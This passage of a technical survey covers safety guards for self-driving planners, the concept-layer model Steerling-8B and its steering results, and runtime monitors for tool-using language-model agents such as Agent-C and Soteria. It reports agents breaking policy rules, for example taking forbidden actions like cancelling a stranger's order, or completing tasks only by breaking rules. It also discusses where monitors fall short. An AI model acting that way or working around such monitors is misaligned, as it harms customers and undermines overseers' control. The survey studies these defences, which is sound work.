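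Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one has familiar objects and the other has unfamiliar ones. The driving score is based on progress along the route, with deductions for violations.

| Measure | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
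| Routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

On the benchmark where TFv6 was weak, the guard reduced collisions with pedestrians from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with other vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. However, the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, and ran out of time more often. On another benchmark with mostly familiar situations, where TFv6 already did well, the share of successful routes fell from 99.0% to 94.8% with the guard. The results for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard and those with the guard from new runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

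The guard can act only on the output of perception, and it can't plan a better route. When TFv6 steered into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car. On the same benchmark, a rule-based driver that received the simulator's true state completed 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes, although the benchmark's designers had adapted that driver to these hazards. This result suggests how much a better description and a better planner could add. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that also received the true state, completed only 58.0%, so perfect perception is not enough if the planner is poor.

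*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compares planners that all start from detected objects, so its results don't cover driving directly from pixels. The paper's own system has a rule-based and a learned planner each propose a path, rejects any path it predicts will cause a collision, and picks the better of those left. If it rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop. The table gives scores out of 100 for 1,118 scenes from the nuPlan benchmark and for the more unusual scenes of interPlan, with other cars reacting to the tested one.

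| Planner | nuPlan | interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive, learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| FlowDrive*, learned with added selection steps | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| GIGAFLOW, learned by playing against itself | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* combined | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Adding rules considerably improved the learned planner FlowDrive. But GIGAFLOW came close to the best score without them, so a learned planner can do very well in ordinary traffic. The gain from combining planners was largest in unusual situations, though interPlan, which tests these, has only 80 scenes.

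The collision check reduced the combined system's collisions on nuPlan from 40 to 16. Each of the two planners caused 25 with its original, weaker check. Le Large and colleagues inspected the remaining 16 and attributed ten to the benchmark, including five with unstable detections or objects that weren't there. They attributed four others to perception errors or to the check's assumption that other road users keep a constant velocity. The combined system needed little extra computation, taking 2.0 seconds per scene compared with 1.7 for FlowDrive* alone.

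### What regulators inspect

Regulators mostly examine how a company manages safety and how the whole car behaves. Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, assesses safety management, safety concepts and the driving system, and writes expert reports for the German approval authority. In March 2026 it recommended Mobileye's safety management system under this regulation, according to S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system*. The regulation doesn't prescribe an architecture, so a manufacturer may use an end-to-end network if it can make a convincing case that the car is safe.

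In response to the Tempe crash, the US NTSB recommended requiring companies that test such cars to submit safety self-assessments, according to a reply from the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2020). A self-assessment can describe a car's object list and the rules stated over it, but submitting one doesn't require the car to have either.

An older industry standard, ISO 26262, requires companies to trace their technical requirements back to safety goals. It covers hardware failures and software bugs, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with neither can still make a dangerous decision.

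A regulator could also judge a self-driving car by its safety record, without examining how it works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or about every 30 million miles. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Waymo's 200 million miles are enough for a comparison with human drivers, and Waymo reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries. But that distance is only 1/150 of the 30 billion miles needed. The record also covers the whole system, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the explicit objects or the separate check.

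## A language model with a concept layer, Steerling-8B

A self-driving car's software can describe most of what the car encounters with a few kinds of object. Text can be about anything, so a concept layer for a language model needs either a narrow task or a very long list of concepts.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) took the first route. An earlier method had GPT-4 label the concepts in every text, including each new one, which limited it to about 250 texts per dataset. The new method needs no GPT-4 labels and handles classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts. It also extends concept bottlenecks from classifying text to generating it. However, its concept vocabulary is small and made separately for each task. For a collection of news stories, for example, the concepts describe world, sport, business and technology news.

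The company Guide Labs considers such lists far too narrow for a general-purpose model, and built a list of more than 33,000 concepts instead. In February 2026 it released a model trained with them. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the model as the first inherently interpretable language model. It has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), no larger language model designed to be interpretable was publicly available in August 2026. Most of the information below comes from Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

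### Three parts of every score

Language models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, a network of 32 layers computes a list of 4,096 numbers, the *hidden state* $h$. An ordinary model then multiplies $h$ by a list of weights $W_y$ to get a score for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. Steerling fills in several masked positions at a time, in blocks of 64 tokens, but computes scores the same way.

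The concept layer sits between the hidden state and the scores, and splits both into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{score}(y) = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

The first part, $\hat k$, comes from 33,732 *known concepts*, with names such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". A small network uses $h$ to compute a value $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for each concept. Each concept also has a learned vector $K_i$, and $\hat k$ is the sum of the products $k_i K_i$. The model builds $\hat u$ in the same way from 101,196 unnamed *unknown concepts*, which it forms by itself during training. The last part, $\varepsilon$, is a residual channel containing whatever the concepts leave out. In the final model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones are used at each position.

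In an invented example, the model has to complete "My landlord won't return my" with either "deposit" or "calls". The known concept "tenancy law" has a value of 0.9, and one unknown concept has a value of 0.5.

| Part of the score | "deposit" | "calls" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.0 |

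If these are the only two candidates, "deposit" has a probability of 73%. Setting "tenancy law" to 0 and leaving the rest unchanged changes the scores to 1.4 and 3.1, which lowers the probability of "deposit" to 15%. An auditor can work this out from the table without running the model again.

Guide Labs adds up these contributions over a passage to show which concepts contributed most. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, a version of Steerling trained to follow instructions advised spreading the risk. The top concepts for one passage of the answer included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". An auditor can learn from these concepts what the passage was about, but not why the model advised against putting everything into one stock.

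### Where the concept labels come from

Guide Labs automated the labeling because a trillion tokens were too many to label by hand. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each, and had the language model Mistral Small tag every chunk with short phrases about its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted them into 80,000 groups, and Mistral scored each group's coherence. Guide Labs dropped about 17,000 incoherent groups, had Mistral name the others, and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 topics. It then added about 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 categories relevant to alignment. A smaller model learned to assign these labels and applied them to 11 billion chunks of training text.

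To check the names, Guide Labs showed volunteers only the words that were unusually common in chunks with a given concept. For a sample of 100 concepts, volunteers recognised a concept in the words in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a second round, volunteers rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other volunteers averaged 3.50. This is good evidence for the naming method, but it covers about one concept in a thousand.

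The labels on individual chunks are less reliable than the names. Mistral, now acting as a judge, gave them an average of 2.94 out of 5 for relevance, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. The labelling model can also miss a concept that is present. The training objective treats unlabelled concepts as absent, so it penalises Steerling for detecting the missed concept.

A label applies to a whole chunk, but Steerling needs a value for each token. The training objective combines the token values $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

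$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

If three tokens have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the chunk gets $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \approx 93\%$. One token with a high value is enough to give the whole chunk a high value, so the model has to learn where in the chunk the concept belongs.

The bigger limitation for writing rules is that nearly all the concepts are topics. "Don't write about explosives" is easy to express with them, but "Don't explain how to make explosives" is hard because a recipe and a safety warning share the same topic. Even fewer concepts are relevant to a rule about whether a statement is true or whether the user has consented to something.

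### Training measures against leakage

Steerling's concept values are continuous, so they can carry information that their names don't describe, just as a bird classifier's can. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's calculated contribution to a token's score would be correct, but its name would describe only part of what contributed.

The main countermeasure borrows from the independent training of Koh and colleagues, in which the label predictor learns from true concepts. At the start of training, Steerling's output layer always receives the known part computed from the labels instead of from the model's predictions. The share of substitutions then falls to one half. In a test with a smaller model, letting the share fall to zero this early left capability unchanged but made the concepts less meaningful. Mistral rated how well each concept's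 strongest tokens matched its name, and the average rating dropped from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5.

The substitutions have to end before people use the model, because no labels are available then. Guide Labs phased the substitutions out completely in the last stage of training, which used 150 billion tokens. After that, training to predict text could again push extra information into the concept values. However, the objective still rewarded agreement with the labels until the end of training, except during four short phases that taught the model to respond to steering.

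Another term in the objective trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the labelled concepts leave out of $h$. A further term penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, and later also between the known part and the residual, but it detects only linear relationships. Guide Labs also randomly drops some of the residual during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

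Neither these terms nor Guide Labs' four interpretability metrics measure leakage as Makonnen and colleagues define it, which is how much the predicted concepts reveal beyond the true ones. A "sports" concept that also encoded gender could score well on all four metrics if it detected sports accurately and its strongest tokens were sports words.

### Suppressing a concept

To stop the model from writing about a concept, Guide Labs intervenes in two places. Let $e_c$ be the concept's vector scaled to length 1. The first intervention subtracts a multiple of $e_c$ from the internal state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. This pushes the computation away from the concept before it reaches the concept layer. The second lowers the final scores of tokens associated with the concept:

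$$\text{score}(y) \;\to\; \text{score}(y) - s \cdot \max(0,\; e_c \cdot W_y).$$

The number $s$ sets the strength. The maximum keeps the subtraction from raising the scores of tokens that point away from the concept, which have a negative $e_c \cdot W_y$. Suppose $e_c \cdot W_y$ is 4 for "deposit" and −3 for "breakpoints", and $s$ is 1. Plain subtraction would lower the score of "deposit" by 4 but raise the score of "breakpoints" by 3, and the model might start writing about breakpoints unprompted. With the maximum, the score of "breakpoints" doesn't change. Guide Labs ran into this problem when it suppressed a publishing concept with plain subtraction, which promoted "breakpoints" and "problem".

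The amount subtracted depends on the token and the concept but not on the context. If "deposit" is associated with tenancy law, suppressing tenancy law also makes the word less likely in a sentence about banks or river mud. Unlike a shield, the method can't guarantee that the model avoids the topic, because it changes only probabilities and leaves the forbidden output possible.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) provides outside evidence that concept control works at the level of words. It steered Steerling away from groups of related concepts and measured the total probability of the tokens associated with each group. This suppression brought the probability close to zero, and steering towards the concepts raised it again.

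### Effects on harmful and harmless outputs

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026) reports tests of concept control on prompts asking for help with weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. Concept control reduced the share of prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. A LLaMA model of similar size that Guide Labs had fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples had a higher rate than 29%, although fine-tuning Steerling itself would have made a fairer comparison.

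The experiment combined suppression with *response steering*, which copies the pattern of concept values from a chosen answer, such as "I cannot help with that", and imposes it on the model. The steered model refused when asked which household materials could make an explosive device. Response steering is much less selective than switching off one concept. Guide Labs reported no results for harmless prompts, so the drop from 80% to 29% doesn't show whether the model could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A model that refused everything would have scored 0%. If the operator applies steering only to harmful prompts, a separate detector has to identify them first, and the result also depends on that detector.

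The best data on side effects come from tests that steer towards a concept. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, steered the model towards each of 100 concepts on 20 prompts and had Mistral rate the results from 0 to 2. The average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371, or 84% of its original score.

The technical report contains a less favorable comparison. Guide Labs tested a model from the end of the main training run on 72 concepts, and also tried naming and describing each concept in the prompt.

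| Method | Concept expressed | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| Concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 |
| Steering, after the last training stage | 1.247 | 1.064 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but prompting gave much better text. Before the last training stage, roughly a third of concepts never became active, no matter how strongly Guide Labs steered toward them. Guide Labs links this problem to rarer concepts. It concluded that the model could not respond to such interventions because its training had not included them. Guide Labs therefore included the four short steering phases in the last stage. In a separate test, adding these phases improved steering and left benchmark scores almost unchanged.

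So a direction in the model that correctly represents a concept isn't necessarily a good way to control it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on a medical task, where the aim was to correct a model's errors, which is much harder than making it avoid some words. It replaced Steerling's predicted concept values with chosen ones, tried other methods on an ordinary language model, and concluded that such methods can't correct errors even when the model's internal representations are nearly perfect.

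### Parameters and benchmark scores

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. It would account for 89% in a model with a 10-million-parameter network and less than 1% in the largest current models. The share falls as models get larger because the layer grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the rest of the network grows roughly with the square of that length.

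This holds only if the list of concepts stays the same. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. Steerling stores two sets of 4,096 weights for every known concept, one to detect it and one to represent it. A million known concepts would therefore need 8.2 billion weights, about as many as the whole model has now. Guide Labs already compresses the weights for unknown concepts, and a much longer list of known ones would probably need similar compression.

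The table compares Steerling with other models of about the same size, none of which has a concept layer. Guide Labs took the other models' scores from published reports.

| Model | Average of seven tests | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
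| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Guide Labs summarises these results as within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The other six models average 57.8, so Steerling is 6.2 points, or 11%, below them. Individually, the gaps range from 3.4 points ahead of LLaMA2 to 15.7 points behind OLMo 2. Steerling beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on average only because of the school maths test. Without that test, Steerling would average 52.9, LLaMA2 54.0 and DeepSeek 54.6.

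These scores don't show how much the concept layer lowers performance. Steerling's school maths score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 in the last training stage, which added maths data. Its general knowledge had suffered earlier because the training schedule masked too many tokens. Both effects are large and largely unrelated to concepts. A clean test would be to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept layer. That would be expensive, and Guide Labs doesn't report such a test.

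### Whether the cost stays fixed

Guide Labs did run matched comparisons on smaller models. It trained both ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models like Steerling, with and without the concept layer. For each budget of computation $C$ it trained several sizes of model and estimated the lowest *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It then fitted a curve of the form

$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha},$$

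in which a more negative $\alpha$ means that extra computation reduces the loss faster. A separate fit estimated the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computation and data. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

| Models | Loss exponent $\alpha$ | Exponent for the best model size | Estimated loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 0.528 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
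| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 0.621 | 1.19 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 0.632 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 0.503 | 1.94 (1.00 to 2.10) |

The curves for models with concepts and for ordinary models have different exponents, so they don't stay a fixed distance apart, although Guide Labs concludes that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset and that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. Taken literally, the exponents mean that the models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

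Guide Labs doesn't believe this either. It points out that the list of concepts is the same size in every model, so the smallest models use most of their parameters for it and do worse than they otherwise would, which makes the curve look too steep. The explanation is convincing, but it also undermines the conclusion. Nobody knows how steep the curve would be without this bias. It could be flatter than the ordinary models' curve, in which case the performance gap would widen with scale.

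The estimated floors are another warning sign. For left-to-right models trained on the same text, the floor should reflect how unpredictable the text is, and adding a concept layer can't make the text more predictable. Yet the estimate drops from 1.86 to 1.19 when the layer is added, and the intervals don't overlap. Adding the layer also moves the exponent for the best model size in opposite directions in the two families. For diffusion models with concepts, the technical report gives this exponent as 0.503 in its tables, which is below the value for ordinary diffusion models, and as 0.686 in an appendix, which is above it.

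The matched comparison also covers a narrow range of training compute. Guide Labs trained both versions only with between about $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, while Steerling used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, roughly 700 times the top of that range. The better of two fits to the small models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a decent prediction for so much more compute, but it doesn't show what loss the same model would have reached without concepts.

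An earlier post was more direct about the price. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, acknowledged a modest constant penalty in loss or error at equal computation. A modest penalty in loss can be expensive, because loss falls so slowly as computation grows. With an exponent of −0.060, making up for a loss that is 1% higher takes about 18% more computation, and making up for 5% takes about 2.3 times as much:

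$$1.01^{1/0.06} \approx 1.18, \qquad 1.05^{1/0.06} \approx 2.3.$$

The experiments make it unlikely that a concept layer ruins a language model, which was a reasonable fear, but they are too small to establish that any loss in performance stays fixed.

### How much the sum explains

The three parts of a score always add up to it exactly, because the residual is defined as whatever remains of $h$ after subtracting the concepts. Replacing the trained concept detectors with random ones would therefore change the explanation but not the text the finished model writes. Editing a concept has an effect only because the editor holds the residual fixed.

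In an earlier version, which Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025, the output layer received only the two concept parts, so all information had to pass through them. According to the technical report, Guide Labs kept a residual because training a smaller model without one reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best of four continuations, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing.

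The concepts therefore explain more of the output when the residual is smaller. Guide Labs calls the residual a small correction term on its software page, and found that removing it from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the test on the smaller model, because Steerling was trained with a residual and was also trained to work without parts of it.

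Guide Labs' main figure is the *concept contribution*, which is 87.6% for the final model:

$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}.$$

The numerator includes the unknown concepts, which have no names and outnumber the known ones three to one, so the value can be high even when the known concepts contribute little. The measure also ignores signs. If the known part of a score is 5, the unknown part is −5 and the residual is 1, the concept contribution is 91%, even though the two concept parts cancel and the total equals the residual. Reporting the known part separately, with its sign, would be more useful to an auditor.

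Even a large known part would explain only the last step. The 32 layers before it compute the concept values, and they are as opaque as those in any other language model. The network that reads bone spurs from an X-ray is also opaque, but there the step from concepts to grade is a real part of the diagnosis. In Steerling, the last step mostly turns topics into words. By the time "Risk and Danger" becomes active, the earlier layers have probably determined the advice about the stock. Guide Labs accepts this limit and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many concept methods have a single concept stage near the output and proposes concept bottlenecks at several layers instead.

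A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* on GreaterWrong raised a different objection soon after the release. Steerling's training rewards concept values that match the labels, and the post argued that this could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The post had no reply from Guide Labs, but the technical report partly answers it. When the residual is held fixed, changing a concept's value changes the scores by exactly the calculated amount, so the concepts do have a causal effect on the output. This doesn't address whether the layers below used the concept to reach a decision, which was the more important half of the objection.

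On Hacker News, another critic said that explaining single tokens without explaining how the model reasons was like explaining shadows on a wall. Julius Adebayo, the head of Guide Labs, replied as adebayoj that he mostly agreed, but that Steerling could also identify the concept responsible for a passage and the training data that caused it. The technical report withdraws the claim about training data. Steerling finds the training texts most similar to a passage, and Guide Labs states that this similarity doesn't show that those texts influenced what the model wrote.

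## Monitoring language-model agents through their tool calls

Steerling's named concepts mostly describe the topics a language model writes about, so they are little help in monitoring a model that can also cancel a booking or issue a refund. A language-model *agent* does such things through *tools*, which are functions that software outside the model runs for it. To cancel a booking, the model writes a *tool call* with the function's name and arguments, such as "cancel reservation RES123". The software then runs the function and returns the result.

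The calls so far, with their arguments and results, form the *trace*. This state abstraction keeps what the agent did through its tools and discards the conversation and the model's reasoning. Rules can refer to the trace even if nobody can interpret the model. The labelling function is mostly a parser, so it makes far fewer mistakes than an object detector, which can miss a pedestrian. Every tool call, such as a cancellation, has to pass through the program that runs it, so that program can't miss one.

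Violations are also easier to prevent in tool calls than in a moving car. The booking doesn't change until the program runs the call, so a checker can first add the proposed call to the trace, test the rules, and refuse the call if it would break one. A shield for a physical system needs a model of what the surroundings might do next, but checking most rules about tool calls doesn't require one. The difficulty is deciding what to do after a refusal, because the customer still wants the problem solved.

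### A cancellation rule in words and in logic

Suppose an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after retrieving the details of that same reservation. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, include this among 24 rules for an airline agent. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists r \in \text{Retrieve}:\quad r \prec c \;\wedge\; \text{id}(r) = \text{id}(c).$$

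Every cancellation $c$ in the trace must come after a retrieval $r$ with the same reservation number ($r \prec c$). If the agent retrieves reservation A and then tries to cancel B, the only retrieval in the trace has the wrong number, so the checker blocks the call. If the agent then retrieves B and tries again, the checker allows the call.

The checker must compare reservation numbers, because a checker that recorded only whether the agent had retrieved *some* reservation would have allowed the first attempt. Ordinary linear temporal logic has a fixed set of true-or-false statements, so it would need a separate statement for every reservation number. The formula instead ranges over the calls and compares their arguments, and the checker only has to record which reservations the agent has retrieved.

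The rule ensures that the agent requested the details, but not that the details influenced its decision or are still up to date. It also does not check whether the customer is entitled to cancel, which is left to other rules.

### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules while the model is writing a call. Its rule language has five basic forms. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* requires a later call, *Seq* requires two calls in order, *Forall* restricts every call to a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one call. The cancellation rule is a *Before* rule that also requires the two reservation numbers to match.

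Rules can also refer to earlier results and to the current contents of a database, which Agent-C reads using functions that the tools' developers supply. For example, a shop's agent may open an order only after successfully looking up a customer, and only if that customer owns the order. Another rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card.

Agent-C translates the rules into a first-order formula $\Psi$ and the trace, including the proposed call, into a formula $[\![\tau]\!]$. A program called an SMT solver then tests whether

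$$[\![\tau]\!] \wedge \Psi$$

is satisfiable, which means that some continuation of the trace could still obey every rule. If the solver can't establish this, Agent-C rejects the call. Allowing for continuations matters for *After* rules, such as "close every file you open". Opening a file doesn't break this rule, because the agent can still close it. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and checks again. If a file is still open, the session ends with an error, so Agent-C detects the omission but doesn't close the file. The proof that sessions obey the rules covers only those that end without an error.

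With open-weight models, Agent-C controls generation directly. The model writes a tool name and then the arguments one at a time, and Agent-C checks the type of each argument. The solver then tests the complete call. If the call fails, Agent-C goes back to the tool name and has the model sample again, with a penalty on repeating the rejected choice. Companies that offer closed models don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C prompts those models again from the start. If no attempt succeeds, Agent-C issues a harmless call that records an error instead of running the rejected call.

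With the small open model Qwen3-8B, going back instead of starting again reduced the tokens the model wrote by 40% on retail tasks and 54% on airline tasks, and the agent completed slightly more tasks.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which another language model plays the customer. The most useful measure is the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule:

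$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1 - V_i).$$

$R_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$, and $V_i$ is 1 if it broke any rule while attempting it. Kamath and colleagues call this measure utility. In the table, *conformance* is the share of tasks without a violation, whether or not the agent completed them. DynaGuard is a language model with 8 billion parameters that checks each call against the written policy, and AgentSpec is an earlier rule-based monitor.

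| Model and guardrail | Retail conformance | Retail safe success | Airline conformance | Airline safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
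| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The proof predicts the 100% figures, since Agent-C blocks any call that breaks a rule. The safe success rates are more informative, because a checker that refused everything would also reach perfect conformance. For Qwen3-32B, safe success doubled in both domains. Complying often takes just one extra lookup. In one task, Qwen3-8B tried to open an order immediately. After Agent-C rejected the call, the model looked up the customer by name and postcode and then completed the exchange.

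The stronger models gained much less. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of airline tasks. The guardrail eliminated all those violations but raised safe success by only 1.5 points. In most of these tasks, enforcement therefore stopped a violation without leading to a safe completion.

For each domain, Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling a stranger's order. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 29.4% of the retail tasks and GPT-5 in 3.9%. With Agent-C, no model did so in either domain.

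With Qwen3-32B, enforcement increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds without a guardrail to 480 seconds, and increased peak memory use by 3%. With AgentSpec, the average time was 409 seconds.

### AgentSpec and Soteria

An AgentSpec rule names the event that triggers it, the condition to check, and the response, such as blocking the call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and took only milliseconds per rule. According to Kamath and colleagues, its rules can't refer to the data behind the tools. In one of their tests, an agent with AgentSpec identified its customer correctly and then tried to open someone else's order. Competing researchers translated the rules into AgentSpec's format for these comparisons, so some of its failures may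 come from the translation.

Agent-C and AgentSpec check tool calls as they arise. An agent can obey every rule and still reach a point where no permitted call can complete the task. Soteria (He et al.) is meant to prevent this by having the model write a plan and checking it before the agent calls any tool.

The plan is a small program with branches. Every tool has a *contract* that states what must hold before a call and what will hold afterwards. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A program verifier uses the contracts to work out what could be true at each step of the plan. It checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan has no dead ends, and that every route through it obeys the rules.

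For example, suppose the model plans to retrieve a reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked, and cancel if it was within 24 hours. The airline also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip. The verifier finds a path through the plan that reaches the cancellation without this check and returns the error to the model, which can retry up to eight times. With reusable *sub-plans* for standard procedures, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

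The agent can still depart from its plan, so a monitor also tests each call against the rules. When the monitor refuses a call, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan and can try another approach. The table shows safe success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 on updated versions of the two τ-bench domains and on 43 office and file-handling tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark.

| Tasks | No guardrail | AgentSpec | Soteria | Cost per task, no guardrail | Cost per task, Soteria |
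|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 32 cents | 80 cents |
| Retail | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% | 37 cents | 64 cents |
| Toolathlon | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | 97 cents | 43 cents |

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models tested. Much of the retail gain came from getting the agent to make needed changes more often. Without a guardrail, Opus made the correct change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, and it often gathered all the information and then transferred the customer to a person. The plan specified which change to make and when.

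Soteria adds more overhead in conversations because the model writes a new plan at every turn. On Toolathlon, it needs only one plan per task and wastes fewer steps. But when every completed task is counted, including those that broke the rules, Opus completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. Some of the tasks completed without a guardrail had depended on breaking rules, for example by writing a file without reading it back.

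It is less clear how much the verified plans contribute beyond the monitor. With Gemini 3 Flash on airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 27 to 24, adding sub-plans reduced them to 22, and adding the monitor removed them all. He and colleagues didn't test their monitor without a plan. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria, limited to three retries, averaged 50.8% safe success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

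### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reported far worse results on the same τ-bench tasks. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the first, the model's calls run immediately. In the second, called Triad, the same model plays three roles: a planner proposes the next step, an actor writes the call, and a verifier approves or rejects it. The third, Triad-Safety, adds the domain's rules to the verifier's prompt. Each model ran three times in each arrangement on 165 tasks, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

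| Model and arrangement | Airline success | Airline safe success | Retail success | Retail safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, direct | 22.7% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Triad | 25.3% | 0.7% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Triad-Safety | 23.3% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, direct | 28.7% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, Triad | 26.0% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, Triad-Safety | 25.3% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

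The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but safe success was below 5% in all but one setting. Sah and colleagues describe the 94% as a share of proposed calls in one place and as a share of episodes in another, so it doesn't precisely measure how much the verifier caught.

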